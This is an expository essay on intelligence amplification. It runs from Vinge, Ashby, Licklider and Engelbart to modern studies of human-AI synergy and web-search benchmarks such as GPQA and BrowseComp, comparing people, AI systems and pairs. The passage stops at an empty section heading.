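# Intelligence amplification through computers and networks: whether a person with a computer and the Internet exceeds a person alone

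## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using tools, computers and networks to increase what people can do intellectually. Writers on the subject usually contrast it with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning an independent machine mind. IA keeps the person in the system and adds what the person is short of, such as memory, speed of calculation, access to what others know, or a partner to check the work. The idea goes back to the cybernetics and early computing of the 1950s and 1960s, but the practice is far older, since writing and the abacus both fit the definition. Nobody seriously doubts that tools help people think, but it remains an open question how far a person with a computer and the Internet exceeds a person alone, and whether the gain is large enough to count as a greater intelligence.

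### Vinge's claim

The boldest answer came from a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the paper at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, and it appears in the official proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Vinge saw four routes to such an entity:

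- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vernor Vinge used the term Intelligence Amplification for two routes to superhuman intelligence, computer networks together with their users and close interfaces between people and computers. He defined it broadly, writing that every time people get better at finding information and passing it on to others, they have in some sense achieved an increase over natural intelligence. He thought this approach was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and engineers can build on a working mind without first learning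 how it works.

He proposed software for searching very large sets of possible solutions, with displays that let a person's intuition steer the search, and decision support in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He also wanted local networks that would make a team more effective than its members, and chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer. He saw the fastest progress in the Internet, which he wanted people to use deliberately as a combined human and machine tool. He had hoped IA would be clearly the safer approach, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and people also bring to any competition instincts that evolved for deadlier ones.

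Vinge made a testable claim. He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation, without a network connection, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He did not report any trial of this claim.

### Whose score it is

If somebody had run the trial and the team had got full marks, that score alone would not show why. The PhD might have got full marks without the computer. The computer might have supplied the answers, so that anyone able to type in the questions would have scored the same. Or the two together might have managed something that neither could manage separately.

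In 1993 a computer could not take a written test by itself, because a person had to read each question, work out what it required and choose a program to run. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, writes and, with tools, carries out tasks. It can take a written test by itself, so any trial of Vinge's claim now also needs the machine's score when it works alone.

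Before Vinge spoke, the psychologists Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) had asked in *Partners in Cognition* whether intelligence and ability are properties of the individual or of the joint system of person and machine. The same question has since come up in testing AI. Developers often test their models without a calculator or a web browser to measure something like raw ability, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) likens this to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. The paper attributes intelligence to the individual and the tools together. That may be right philosophically, but it does little to help someone decide whether to buy the tool, train the person or leave the job to the machine. That decision requires separate scores for the person, the machine and the pair on the same tasks.

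The score measures intelligence, which here means success across many intellectual tasks under stated limits of time and resources. The test needs many tasks because a pocket calculator outdoes every person at multiplication but at nothing else. The limits need to be stated because a person with a library, a week and two assistants will solve problems that the same person cannot solve in an hour with no help or materials.

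The time limit matters because Vinge distinguished speed from stronger forms of superhuman intelligence. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly" superhuman, and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed. A dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years, he remarked, might still arrive at no human insight. With a longer time limit, speed counts for less and the result depends more on whether the person or the pair can solve the problem at all.

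IQ tests cover only part of this. They consist of short questions with known answers and take an hour or two, so they do not measure how well someone chooses a problem worth solving, keeps a project going for months, judges whether a source is reliable, or works with other people. An IQ is also a rank relative to a large sample of people who took the test unaided. The publisher sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) at 15. If a candidate looks up the vocabulary questions in an online dictionary, the score no longer has its usual meaning. Some unaided people also come close to full marks, so a team that gets full marks has matched the best human candidates, but the test has no harder questions to show whether the team can do better.

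### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a statistical pooling of 106 experiments, distinguished two results that reports of "successful collaboration" tend to run together. Write H for the person's score alone, A for the AI system's score alone and C for the score of the combination. Then

- **augmentation** means C > H: the person does better with the machine than without it;
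- **synergy** means C > max(H, A): the combination does better than the better of the two working alone.

In an invented example, a person answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, an AI system answers 70, and the person with the AI's advice answers 66. The advice raised the person's score by six points, which is augmentation. The person and the AI together still scored four points below the AI alone, so there was no synergy.

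Suppose the person and the AI are both right on 45 of 100 questions, only the person is right on 15, only the AI on 25, and neither on 15. Because they make different mistakes, each could correct some of the other's. This is called complementarity. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 85. The person in the example gets the 45 shared answers, misses the 15 that both get wrong, and chooses correctly on 21 of the 40 questions where only one of them is right, for a total of 66. Those choices are hardly better than coin tosses, and they prevented the synergy that complementarity made possible.

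Real experiments show the same pattern, and also its opposite. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Points gained over the person | Points gained over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 70% | 66% | +6 | −4 |
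| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Augmentation was larger for the hotel reviews, where the AI alone did better than the pair. If a study had measured only the person and the pair, the hotel reviews would have wrongly looked like the stronger case for collaboration of the two tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it.

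The right comparison depends on whether the AI could do the job alone in practice. They note that augmentation is the sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not share human values. Oversight, in which people check what AI systems produce or do, with or without help from other AI systems, is a clear example. People who check an AI because they do not yet trust it cannot leave the job to that AI, so the test is whether they catch more with help than without. Alignment research, the work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, is a less clear case. A sound result is equally useful whoever found it, which suggests that a researcher with an AI should have to beat the AI working alone. But someone must establish that the result is sound, which is again a problem of oversight.

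Experiments report their results in different units, such as percentages, minutes and grades, so pooling them requires a common unit. One such unit, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's, which would be seven or eight points on an IQ scale.

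In these units, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automatically updated successor to the earlier study, put combinations 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of person and AI. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone, about one in eleven, also included a score for the AI alone. Most published experiments on working with AI therefore cannot show whether synergy occurred.

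A gain in speed and a gain in accuracy may have the same value of g, the common unit, but differ greatly in usefulness to the person who needs the work done. The 2024 study also excluded tasks that the person or the AI cannot perform alone at all, since there is then no separate score to compare. A combination might offer the most on those tasks.

### What stays with the person

Salomon and colleagues distinguished effects *with* a tool, which are what a person can do while using it, from effects *of* a tool, which are what stays with the person once the tool is gone. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* uses the example of a metronome. A pianist may keep better time while it is ticking, but may not still do so a week later without it. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement while working with the machine,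 so an experiment with bored participants could miss either.

Vinge's claim concerns only effects with a tool, meaning how well a person performs while using it. The PhD holder in his example may learn nothing from the workstation and still get top marks. Effects of the tool, meaning lasting changes in what the person can do without it, matter when the tool fails. They also matter when the person has to judge whether the machine's answer is right, since that judgement draws on the person's own knowledge.

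They are hard to measure. Suppose the person from the example scores 60 before getting the AI, 66 with it, and 60 again, their starting score, after losing it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) cautions that a drop after the AI is removed may only mean that a useful resource is missing, and does not by itself show that using the AI damaged anyone's competence. The return to 60 does not prove that the AI was harmless either. If other people spent the same hours practising without the AI and now score 64, the AI user has missed four points of learning that a before-and-after comparison would not reveal.

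A test of lasting effects needs a score from before people use the tool, a score from afterwards without it, and a comparison group that never had it. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) randomly assigned adults to complete a series of structured cognitive tasks with or without ChatGPT, in order to separate better performance on the task from a change in underlying ability. It found greater efficiency but no change in underlying ability. This result applies to short-term use and is weak evidence about harm or benefit that might build up over years.

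### Nielsen's proposed experiment

The PhD holder in Vinge's example worked offline, but the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen was more interested in the Internet connection. In *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, Nielsen recalled that in the early 1990s he had thought of amplification as handing mental chores to one's own computer, starting with multiplication and moving on to harder ones. Later experience changed his mind, and he wrote that he would give up his calculator before Google. He had long thought it would be fun to run a controlled experiment in which two groups take an IQ test and only one has access to the web.

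If the experiment assigned enough people to the groups at random, any reliable difference in average score would be an effect of having the web during the test, because there would be no other systematic difference between the groups. Having the web could raise or lower scores. Under a strict time limit, for example, people who stop to search might finish fewer questions.

A higher score for the web group would show that the web helps people answer IQ questions, some of which people may have posted online with the answers. It would not show that the web helps as much with a problem nobody has solved. To test whether anyone had become more able, both groups would have to take a second test later without the web.

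Nielsen counted Google as a tool for collective intelligence because it draws on the links that millions of people have made between web pages, though he admitted that this stretched the term, since only one person uses it at a time. Comparing his two groups could not separate the contribution of those links from that of the computer itself. If one group had only pen and paper and the other a connected computer, any benefit from the calculator or spreadsheet would count towards the web group's score. Adding a third group with an offline computer would separate the two contributions and also test Vinge's claim.

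Web access now includes LLMs, so a participant can paste in the questions and copy out the answers. The organisers would also have to give the same test to an LLM by itself, under the same time limit. Otherwise a high score in the web group might show only that its members had found an LLM to answer the questions.

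## How a tool can amplify a mind

A researcher who scores the person, the machine and the pair separately can work out how much a tool adds, but not how it helps. Three writers offered explanations in the 1950s and early 1960s, when computers were still too expensive for one person to think with. W. Ross Ashby thought a machine could select answers for a person. J. C. R. Licklider wanted to give the clerical part of thinking to a computer, and Douglas Engelbart expected better tools to change how people organise their work at every level.

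### Selecting the answer

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" comes from Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) begins with the shortage of very clever people. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so Ashby saw little point in looking for a genius to solve society's problems. He suggested that the Romans might likewise have tried to breed stronger slaves, when the real advance in power came from the steam engine. A modern worker's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, but the worker has a thousand horsepower available. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. Ashby took the comparison with power seriously, although an IQ of a million is meaningless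 on a scale that ranks people against each other.

Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. Producing the possibilities is easy. A child who doodles for long enough will write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is one of roughly 2⁷³ possible strings of 13 symbols, if each symbol has 50 possible values. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the same equation in code over a hundred thousand times a second. But the child will also write cos²x + sin²x = 2, so doodling the correct equation doesn't make the child a mathematician. Learning mathematics makes the child more selective, so the child writes less.

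Selection can be measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so selecting one item from N takes log₂N bits. Selecting one item from 1,024 takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Ashby argued that a machine can do more selecting than its designer, even if it selects only what it was built to select. He compared this to power. Medieval engineers could have doubted that a machine could deliver more power than its operator, yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Similarly, a gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve picks out the stones. Ashby also imagined someone who chooses between the only two plumbers he knows, a one-bit selection, and asks a secretary to ring that plumber. The secretary finds the number among 50,000 in the directory,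 which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

Suppose an engineer wants a machine with ten two-position switches to run quietly, and only one of the 1,024 possible settings is quiet. The engineer makes a one-bit choice by attaching a noise meter rather than a power meter. The meter is connected to a device that keeps changing the switches until the reading is low enough. The device makes a 10-bit selection, and the engineer doesn't need to know the quiet setting in advance.

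Ashby had already built something similar, the homeostat. Its four units acted on one another through feedback, and whenever their needles did not settle in the center, the machine changed the conditions inside the units. It drew on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, and Ashby had not worked out which would succeed.

The search can take far too long. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination at one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹⁰ years, and a device a million million times faster would hardly help. But if the searcher can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day. For the ten switches, the device may need 1,024 trials if the noise drops only when all ten are right, but at most 20 if it can judge each switch by itself. Ashby thought social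 and economic problems often divide into parts like this, though he admitted nobody had explored the question adequately. He pointed to other shortcuts, such as using past experience or searching in a model. For example, astronomers found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime.

Choosing the criterion, the rule for accepting or rejecting an answer, is a harder problem, and Ashby's design leaves it to the person. His example was a search for a stable organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. A machine might find a society that meets all three conditions but is intolerable in a way nobody listed. Ashby recognised that choosing the conditions is itself a selection, and that its size depends on the other conditions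 we could have named. The machine does nothing to improve that choice, and any mistake in it carries through to the result. In research, people often disagree about what would count as a good answer, so choosing the criterion may be most of the work.

In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby wrote that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The engineer's single bit was not enough to identify one setting in 1,024. The rest of the information came from the meter, and with a broken meter the device could only pick a setting at random.

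### Dividing the labour

Licklider (1960), an American psychologist who had moved into computing, asked in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* what researchers do all day. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record his own working hours. He soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records, and he scaled the project down.

About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, make a decision or learn something he needed to know. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had used the same measure of speech relative to noise, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then a few seconds finding what he needed.

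Licklider recorded only his own work, and nobody else checked what he counted as thinking. He called the sampling inadequate and hoped that his habits were not typical. If the 85 per cent figure is right, it limits how much faster a computer could have made him. Removing all the preparation would let him do about 6.7 times as much thinking in the same hours, and halving it would let him do about 1.7 times as much. Even these estimates assume that none of the preparation helped him to think, which is doubtful, because people often come to understand their data while plotting it.

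Licklider also found that his choice of what to attempt had depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. A tool's effect on that choice matters more than the time it saves, because someone who can plot a graph in seconds may take up a question that used to look like too much trouble.

The computers of 1960 did little to amplify a user's mind, because the user had to formulate the whole problem in advance. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today and sees a programmer tomorrow. Next week the computer spends five minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds calculating the answer, which it prints on twenty feet of paper after the battle is over. Licklider wanted a computer that would help users work out what to ask, by exposing flaws in their reasoning or producing unexpected results.

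He divided the work according to what each partner did well. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, ask the questions, decide the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare events the program did not cover. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It could also make simple evaluations when there was enough basis for formal statistical analysis. He expected the contributions to blend in places, so it would be hard to say which partner had done what.

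This division of work helps only if handing over a job takes less effort than doing it. Licklider had spent some of his own time teaching an assistant how to plot graphs. He thought the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to the partnership, because people give each other goals, while a programmer had to spell out every step for a computer.

The division also depends on what machines cannot yet do. Licklider expected machines eventually to outdo the human brain at most of the functions then thought unique to it, and he saw the partnership as an interim stage. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative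 in history.

### Reorganising the work

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought that a tool's largest effects might appear outside the task it was made for. He wanted to help people understand complex situations as well as solve problems. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he counted both quicker and better comprehension as increased capability. His longer 1962 report quoted at length from Vannevar Bush's 1945 proposal for the memex, a desk that would store a person's books and papers on microfilm and let the owner link any two items into a lasting trail.

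Engelbart's report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, aims to improve a system he called H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world, and the words and symbols for them. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Methodology covers procedures and strategies, and training enables the person to use all of these. Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term when people jokingly applied it to his project, because he did not expect to make anyone's brain more intelligent. He later accepted it because the whole system would show more intelligence than an unaided human could. This view anticipates the extended mind thesis in philosophy, which holds that tools can be part of a mind.

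Every activity in this system consists of smaller ones. To write a memo, a person has to plan it, develop the content, compose the text, produce a copy and distribute it. Composing involves writing words, which involves making letters, and so on down to movements of the hand. The person may do the first steps for a short memo in their head, but will need pencil and paper for a long one. They must also decide which step to take next. Engelbart called this the executive part of the work. He compared it to a network of contractors and subcontractors who are all the same person, with a limited amount of talent to divide between supervising and doing.

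Complex tasks are made up of simpler ones, so a change to a simple task can alter which complex tasks are practical. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a reading pen. When the user runs the pen along a line of typed text, the machine types the same words again. If retyping by hand takes ten minutes a page, a writer who wants to see a 20-page argument in five different orders has to type 100 pages. That takes nearly 17 hours, so the writer will probably keep the first order. If the new machine produces each version in ten minutes, all five take less than an hour, and the writer can realistically compare whole arguments instead of only changing sentences.

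The change can then spread downwards. Someone who often rearranges arguments has a reason to label each paragraph with the point it supports, which was always possible but used to be more trouble than it was worth.

A shepherd without numbers has to remember what each of 27 sheep looks like to notice that one is missing. With numbers, the shepherd only has to remember "27" and count, which leaves attention for other things. Engelbart thought people had moved from handling bare concepts to using symbols for them, and then to arranging the symbols on paper. In the next stage he described, a computer would store, move and transform the symbols on a screen. He proposed that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads influence both their language and how well they can think.

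He could not yet build the system to test this, so he made an existing tool worse. He tied a pencil to a brick and compared the time needed to write "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization":

| Writing tool | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Pencil | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, larger letters | 42 seconds |

The ordinary pencil was about three times as fast as the brick for writing at normal size, and the typewriter was nearly three times as fast as the pencil. Engelbart thought that in a civilisation with nothing better than the brick, governments and merchants would have kept records quite differently, and fewer people would have bothered with long calculations or careful written arguments.

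That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Engelbart reported one time for each condition, and writing out a given sentence takes hardly any thought. The times show that tools affect the speed of a low-level step, which nobody doubted, but the effect on thinking remains a guess. Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support for his hypothesis. In *Computer Lib/Dream Machines*, the computing writer Ted Nelson (1974) admired the demonstration and explained that Engelbart had resorted to it because he could not yet demonstrate amplification itself.

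Engelbart's theory is also hard to prove wrong. If a new tool makes no difference after a month, its defenders can say that the users have not yet reorganised their work. Engelbart admitted that no existing theory could evaluate the whole system, and he called for experiments. He planned to start with tools for the people who would build the next tools.

### An assistant that can do the high-level steps

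An assistant built on an LLM can now attempt work that Licklider reserved for people. It can suggest a hypothesis, write the program to test it, and assess the result. None of the three writers had such a tool, so we have to infer their predictions about it from the mechanisms they described.

Ashby counts both proposing a hypothesis and looking up a telephone number as selections, so the level of a step makes no difference. A ten-word request can start a search through an enormous number of possible programs. The gain should be largest where a cheap and reliable test rejects wrong answers, as when a program has to pass a set of checks, and smallest where nobody can say what a good answer would look like. If the user leaves the criterion vague, the assistant has to fill it in and so does even more of the selecting, but the result serves the user's purpose only if the assistant has guessed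 that purpose correctly.

If Licklider's mechanism is right, the partnership should improve at first and later lose its advantage over the machine alone. Assistants now accept goals in ordinary language, which removes much of the obstacle he worried about most. But dividing the work improves the result only while the person does some part of it better than the machine. Once the assistant is also better at forming hypotheses and judging results, a person who overrules it will usually make the answer worse. The pair may still outperform the person alone (augmentation), but it won't outperform the assistant alone (synergy). Different tasks could reach that point at different times, as the contrast between fake hotel reviews and bird images suggests.

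Engelbart expected computers to help at many levels and complained that most people pictured them helping only with existing work. He expected significant gains even from a computer that helped only with planning and supervising. He would predict a modest gain when someone gives an assistant one step of an old routine, and a larger one after months of changing the routine to suit the assistant, so a trial lasting an afternoon would miss most of the gain.

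Engelbart's framework also suggests how such an assistant could do harm. In his view, a person reads, drafts and rearranges in order to understand enough to make the key decision. If the assistant researches, writes and checks the memo, the memo may be excellent, but its supposed author may be unable to answer a question about it. That person would then be poorly placed to choose the next goal, or to notice that the assistant had misunderstood the last one.

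Researchers could distinguish between these predictions with a long trial that also measures how well the assistant performs alone. If Ashby's mechanism is at work, the gain should be larger on tasks that have a reliable test. If Licklider was right about the interim, the pair's lead over the assistant alone should shrink with each better model. If Engelbart was right, the gain should keep growing for months while the model stays the same.

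## What Internet access adds to one person

Internet access gives a person what other people have written down. Michael Nielsen, who proposed giving an IQ test to one group with the web and one without, argued in *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence* that computers help groups more easily than individuals because people have to put thoughts into words or other symbols to share them. Software can store, sort and link those symbols, but it has no access to a thought that stays in someone's head. Readers have to turn the symbols back into something they understand, so how much the web adds to a person depends partly on what that person already knows.

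### What a search needs from the searcher

Suppose the upstairs radiators in a house stay cold while the ones downstairs are hot. Someone who assumes this is normal for old radiators won't look it up. Someone who suspects a fault may search for "cold radiator" and find pages about trapped air, sludge, stuck valves and low water pressure. Air collects at the top of a radiator and sludge at the bottom, so a person who knows to feel both can narrow the search. The remaining pages may come from a plumber, a manufacturer, a forum and a company that sells new boilers, and the reader has to work out which of them has a reason to exaggerate. The reader also has to check how the advice fits together, because letting air out of a sealed heating system lowers its pressure, which may be explained only on another page.

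This person noticed a gap in their knowledge, wrote a search query, judged the sources and combined what they found. Each step relied on prior knowledge, in this case little more than the idea that a heating system contains water under pressure. A question about quantum chemistry requires much more.

People do most of this work silently, which makes it hard to study. AI search agents, which are LLMs that search and read the web by themselves, leave a record of every query. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. More than half of each agent's queries followed up an idea from its own reasoning rather than something it had read. When agents found evidence that supported the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time.

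The same researchers then tested six models without a search tool. The models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions, counting a question as answered if at least one of four attempts was correct. The average fell to 6.2% when the models could search a fixed library of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answers. It seems the models could often produce a correct answer from memory, but abandoned it after reading plausible documents about something else.

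*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of search questions about Korean subjects, shows how agents go wrong when combining evidence. One question required the agent to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. The agent started with the clues about the song, settled on the wrong drama, and returned a song from it. Another question asked for a pop group that met several conditions. The agent looked up the conditions separately, never checked them against a single list of groups, and chose a group that failed one of them. Doubling the limit from 10 searches to 20 did little to help, lowering one model's accuracy by one percentage point and raising another's by four.

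People may not search the way LLMs do, so these records only illustrate how a search can fail after the right page has turned up. We need tests of people to measure how much Internet access helps them.

### Graduate science questions

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the design of GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023 as a set of questions that a search engine would not help much with. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right with unrestricted web access, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Specialists who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

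Blind guessing would score 25%, so the non-experts did only nine percentage points better than chance. If a person knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% to knowing 53%. This model is crude because people can often rule out one or two options, but half an hour on the web still fell far short of replacing training in the subject.

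The scores don't include non-experts working without the web, so they don't show exactly how much it helped. If such a group would have scored at least as well as chance, the web added at most nine points. The writers also designed the questions to be hard to answer by searching, so the result is weak evidence of how much the web helps with everyday questions.

The non-experts probably had enough information available to them, since much of the science behind the questions is in textbooks and papers that anyone can find. But the questions require several steps of reasoning, and a reader who doesn't know which principle applies can't search for it by name and may not recognise it if they come across it.

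AI systems have since overtaken the specialists. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists 96.0% for Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, so they are not directly comparable with the 34% and 65%. A question entered the subset only if both specialists were right and most of the non-experts were wrong, which builds a large gap between the two groups into the selection. LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI tests, gives the specialists' accuracy on the subset as 81.3%. If both specialists had to be right, that figure should be 100%, so either the real rule must have been looser or the figure comes from a different count. LabIndex also cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which makes small differences between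 the top models meaningless.

A non-expert who copied the answers of one of these models would raise their score from about 34% to over 90%. That is a large augmentation but not synergy, because the person would do no better than the model alone.

### Facts that are hard to find

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. It has 1,266 questions with short answers. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* explains that the question writers started from a fact and wrote a question that would be hard to trace back to it. One question might describe a college only by a three-day event it held one year and a graduation ceremony the next. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers made sure that another person could not answer within ten minutes and that the AI systems of the time could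 not answer at all. In Ashby's terms, the searcher has a clear criterion but an enormous selection to make.

People attempted 1,255 of the questions, with up to two hours for each. They answered 29.2% of them, and 86.4% of those answers matched the official one, so they were right on about 25% of the questions, or roughly 317. They were experienced question writers, and less practised people would probably have done worse.

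The web probably accounts for nearly all of that 25%, because hardly anyone would know such facts from memory. On GPQA it adds nine points at most, and I think the likely reason for the difference is the kind of knowledge involved. An ordinary reader who reaches the right page in BrowseComp can usually see that it contains the answer. The hard part is finding the page, and persistence helps with that more than expertise does.

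AI scores on BrowseComp rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored close to zero even with browsing, while the company's Deep Research agent, trained for this kind of task, reached 51.5% in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI listed 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Steel.dev, a public score tracker, ranks a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents first with 92.2%, although its notes list 93.3% for a team of Claude Mythos 5 agents. The developers measured most of these scores themselves.

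They also overstate how well the systems search. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that answers to BrowseComp questions had leaked onto the public web, where they may end up in a model's training data. Even without leaks, a model trained on most of the web may be able to produce an obscure fact without searching. In the tests for *LiveBrowseComp*, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in four attempts without a search tool.

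Newer tests try to prevent this by asking about recent events. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Wang and colleagues had AI agents write 800 questions whose answers depend on information from 2026. For each test, the table compares people who had a web browser but no AI assistant with one of the stronger AI systems.

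| Test | People with the web | AI with the web | AI without the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 25% (two hours) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | up to 44.5% in four attempts (MiniMax M2.5) |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | 31% (at least two hours before giving up) | 43.2% (GPT-5.4) | under 2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 22% (two hours) | 46.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 9.0% |
| *K-BrowseComp*, sample of 60 | 15% (30 minutes) | 43% (GPT-5.5) | – |

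People do about equally well whether the facts are old or new. The annotators who solved 31% of the *LiveBrowseComp* questions solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions under the same rules. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on BrowseComp, so its lead over these people shrank from 42 points to 12 when the facts were new. MiniMax M2.5 scored twice as high as they did on BrowseComp but slightly lower than they did on *LiveBrowseComp*. Both models are older than Astra, and the researchers did not use some of the methods commercial agents use to manage long searches, so current products may do better. But agents still fail at many difficult searches. The best system scored 31.68% on *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which has 423 questions that require agents to search in 13 languages and through images, audio and maps as well as text.

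The people in the Korean test were also better at knowing when they had failed. Four native speakers shared the 60 questions. They gave 9 right answers and 7 wrong ones, and ran out of time on the other 44. GPT-5.5 gave 26 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and declined to answer 10. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, both would score two. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had 30 minutes instead of the usual two hours. It is also unfair to the model, since half the questions came from a set designed around the weaknesses of AI agents. Whether the person or the model is more useful depends on how much harm would come from acting on a wrong answer.

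### What people remember after looking something up

These tests measure a tool's effects while people are using it. The best-known study of the effects that remain afterward is *Google effects on memory* (2011). In four experiments, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found that when people expected to have future access to information, they remembered less of it and more about where to find it. They also found that difficult questions made people think about computers.

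Wegner thought people had always done something similar with each other. In a family or an office, nobody has to remember everything. Harvard Magazine's *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function* quotes him as saying, "You just have to remember who knows it." On this view, people now use the Internet as they would a very knowledgeable member of the group. A person who forgets a phone number but remembers that it is in their phone saves some effort and loses very little.

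FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and marks it as failed. Camerer and colleagues made that attempt in 2018, as part of a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. After two rounds of data collection, they found a difference in the same direction as the original, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time.

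Camerer and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours of printed words, as *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* explains. They did not test the memory results. If the trivia questions had made people think about computers, computer-related words should have distracted them and slowed them down. A second replication of this task, reported in the same paper, also found no conclusive evidence of this effect. McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated* adds that Camerer's team could not reach the original researchers to confirm procedural details, so their replication may have differed from the original experiment in some way that matters.

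The claim that hard questions make people think of computers therefore looks weak. The claim that people remember where to find information instead of the information itself has not been refuted, but these replications don't add support for it. Even if it is right, it shows only that people are less likely to recall facts they expect to find again, not that their memory has become worse in general.

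A more worrying effect would be that people mistake the web's knowledge for their own. Fisher and colleagues in 2015, and Ward in 2021, reported studies in which people did this after searching online. Someone who wrongly believes they understand heating systems will have trouble with the first step of the next search, which is noticing what they don't know. They may also volunteer for a task they can't do offline, or dismiss a specialist who disagrees with them. Asking people how much they know cannot detect the problem, so researchers have to compare the scores people predict with the scores they get without the web.

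### Practising with an LLM

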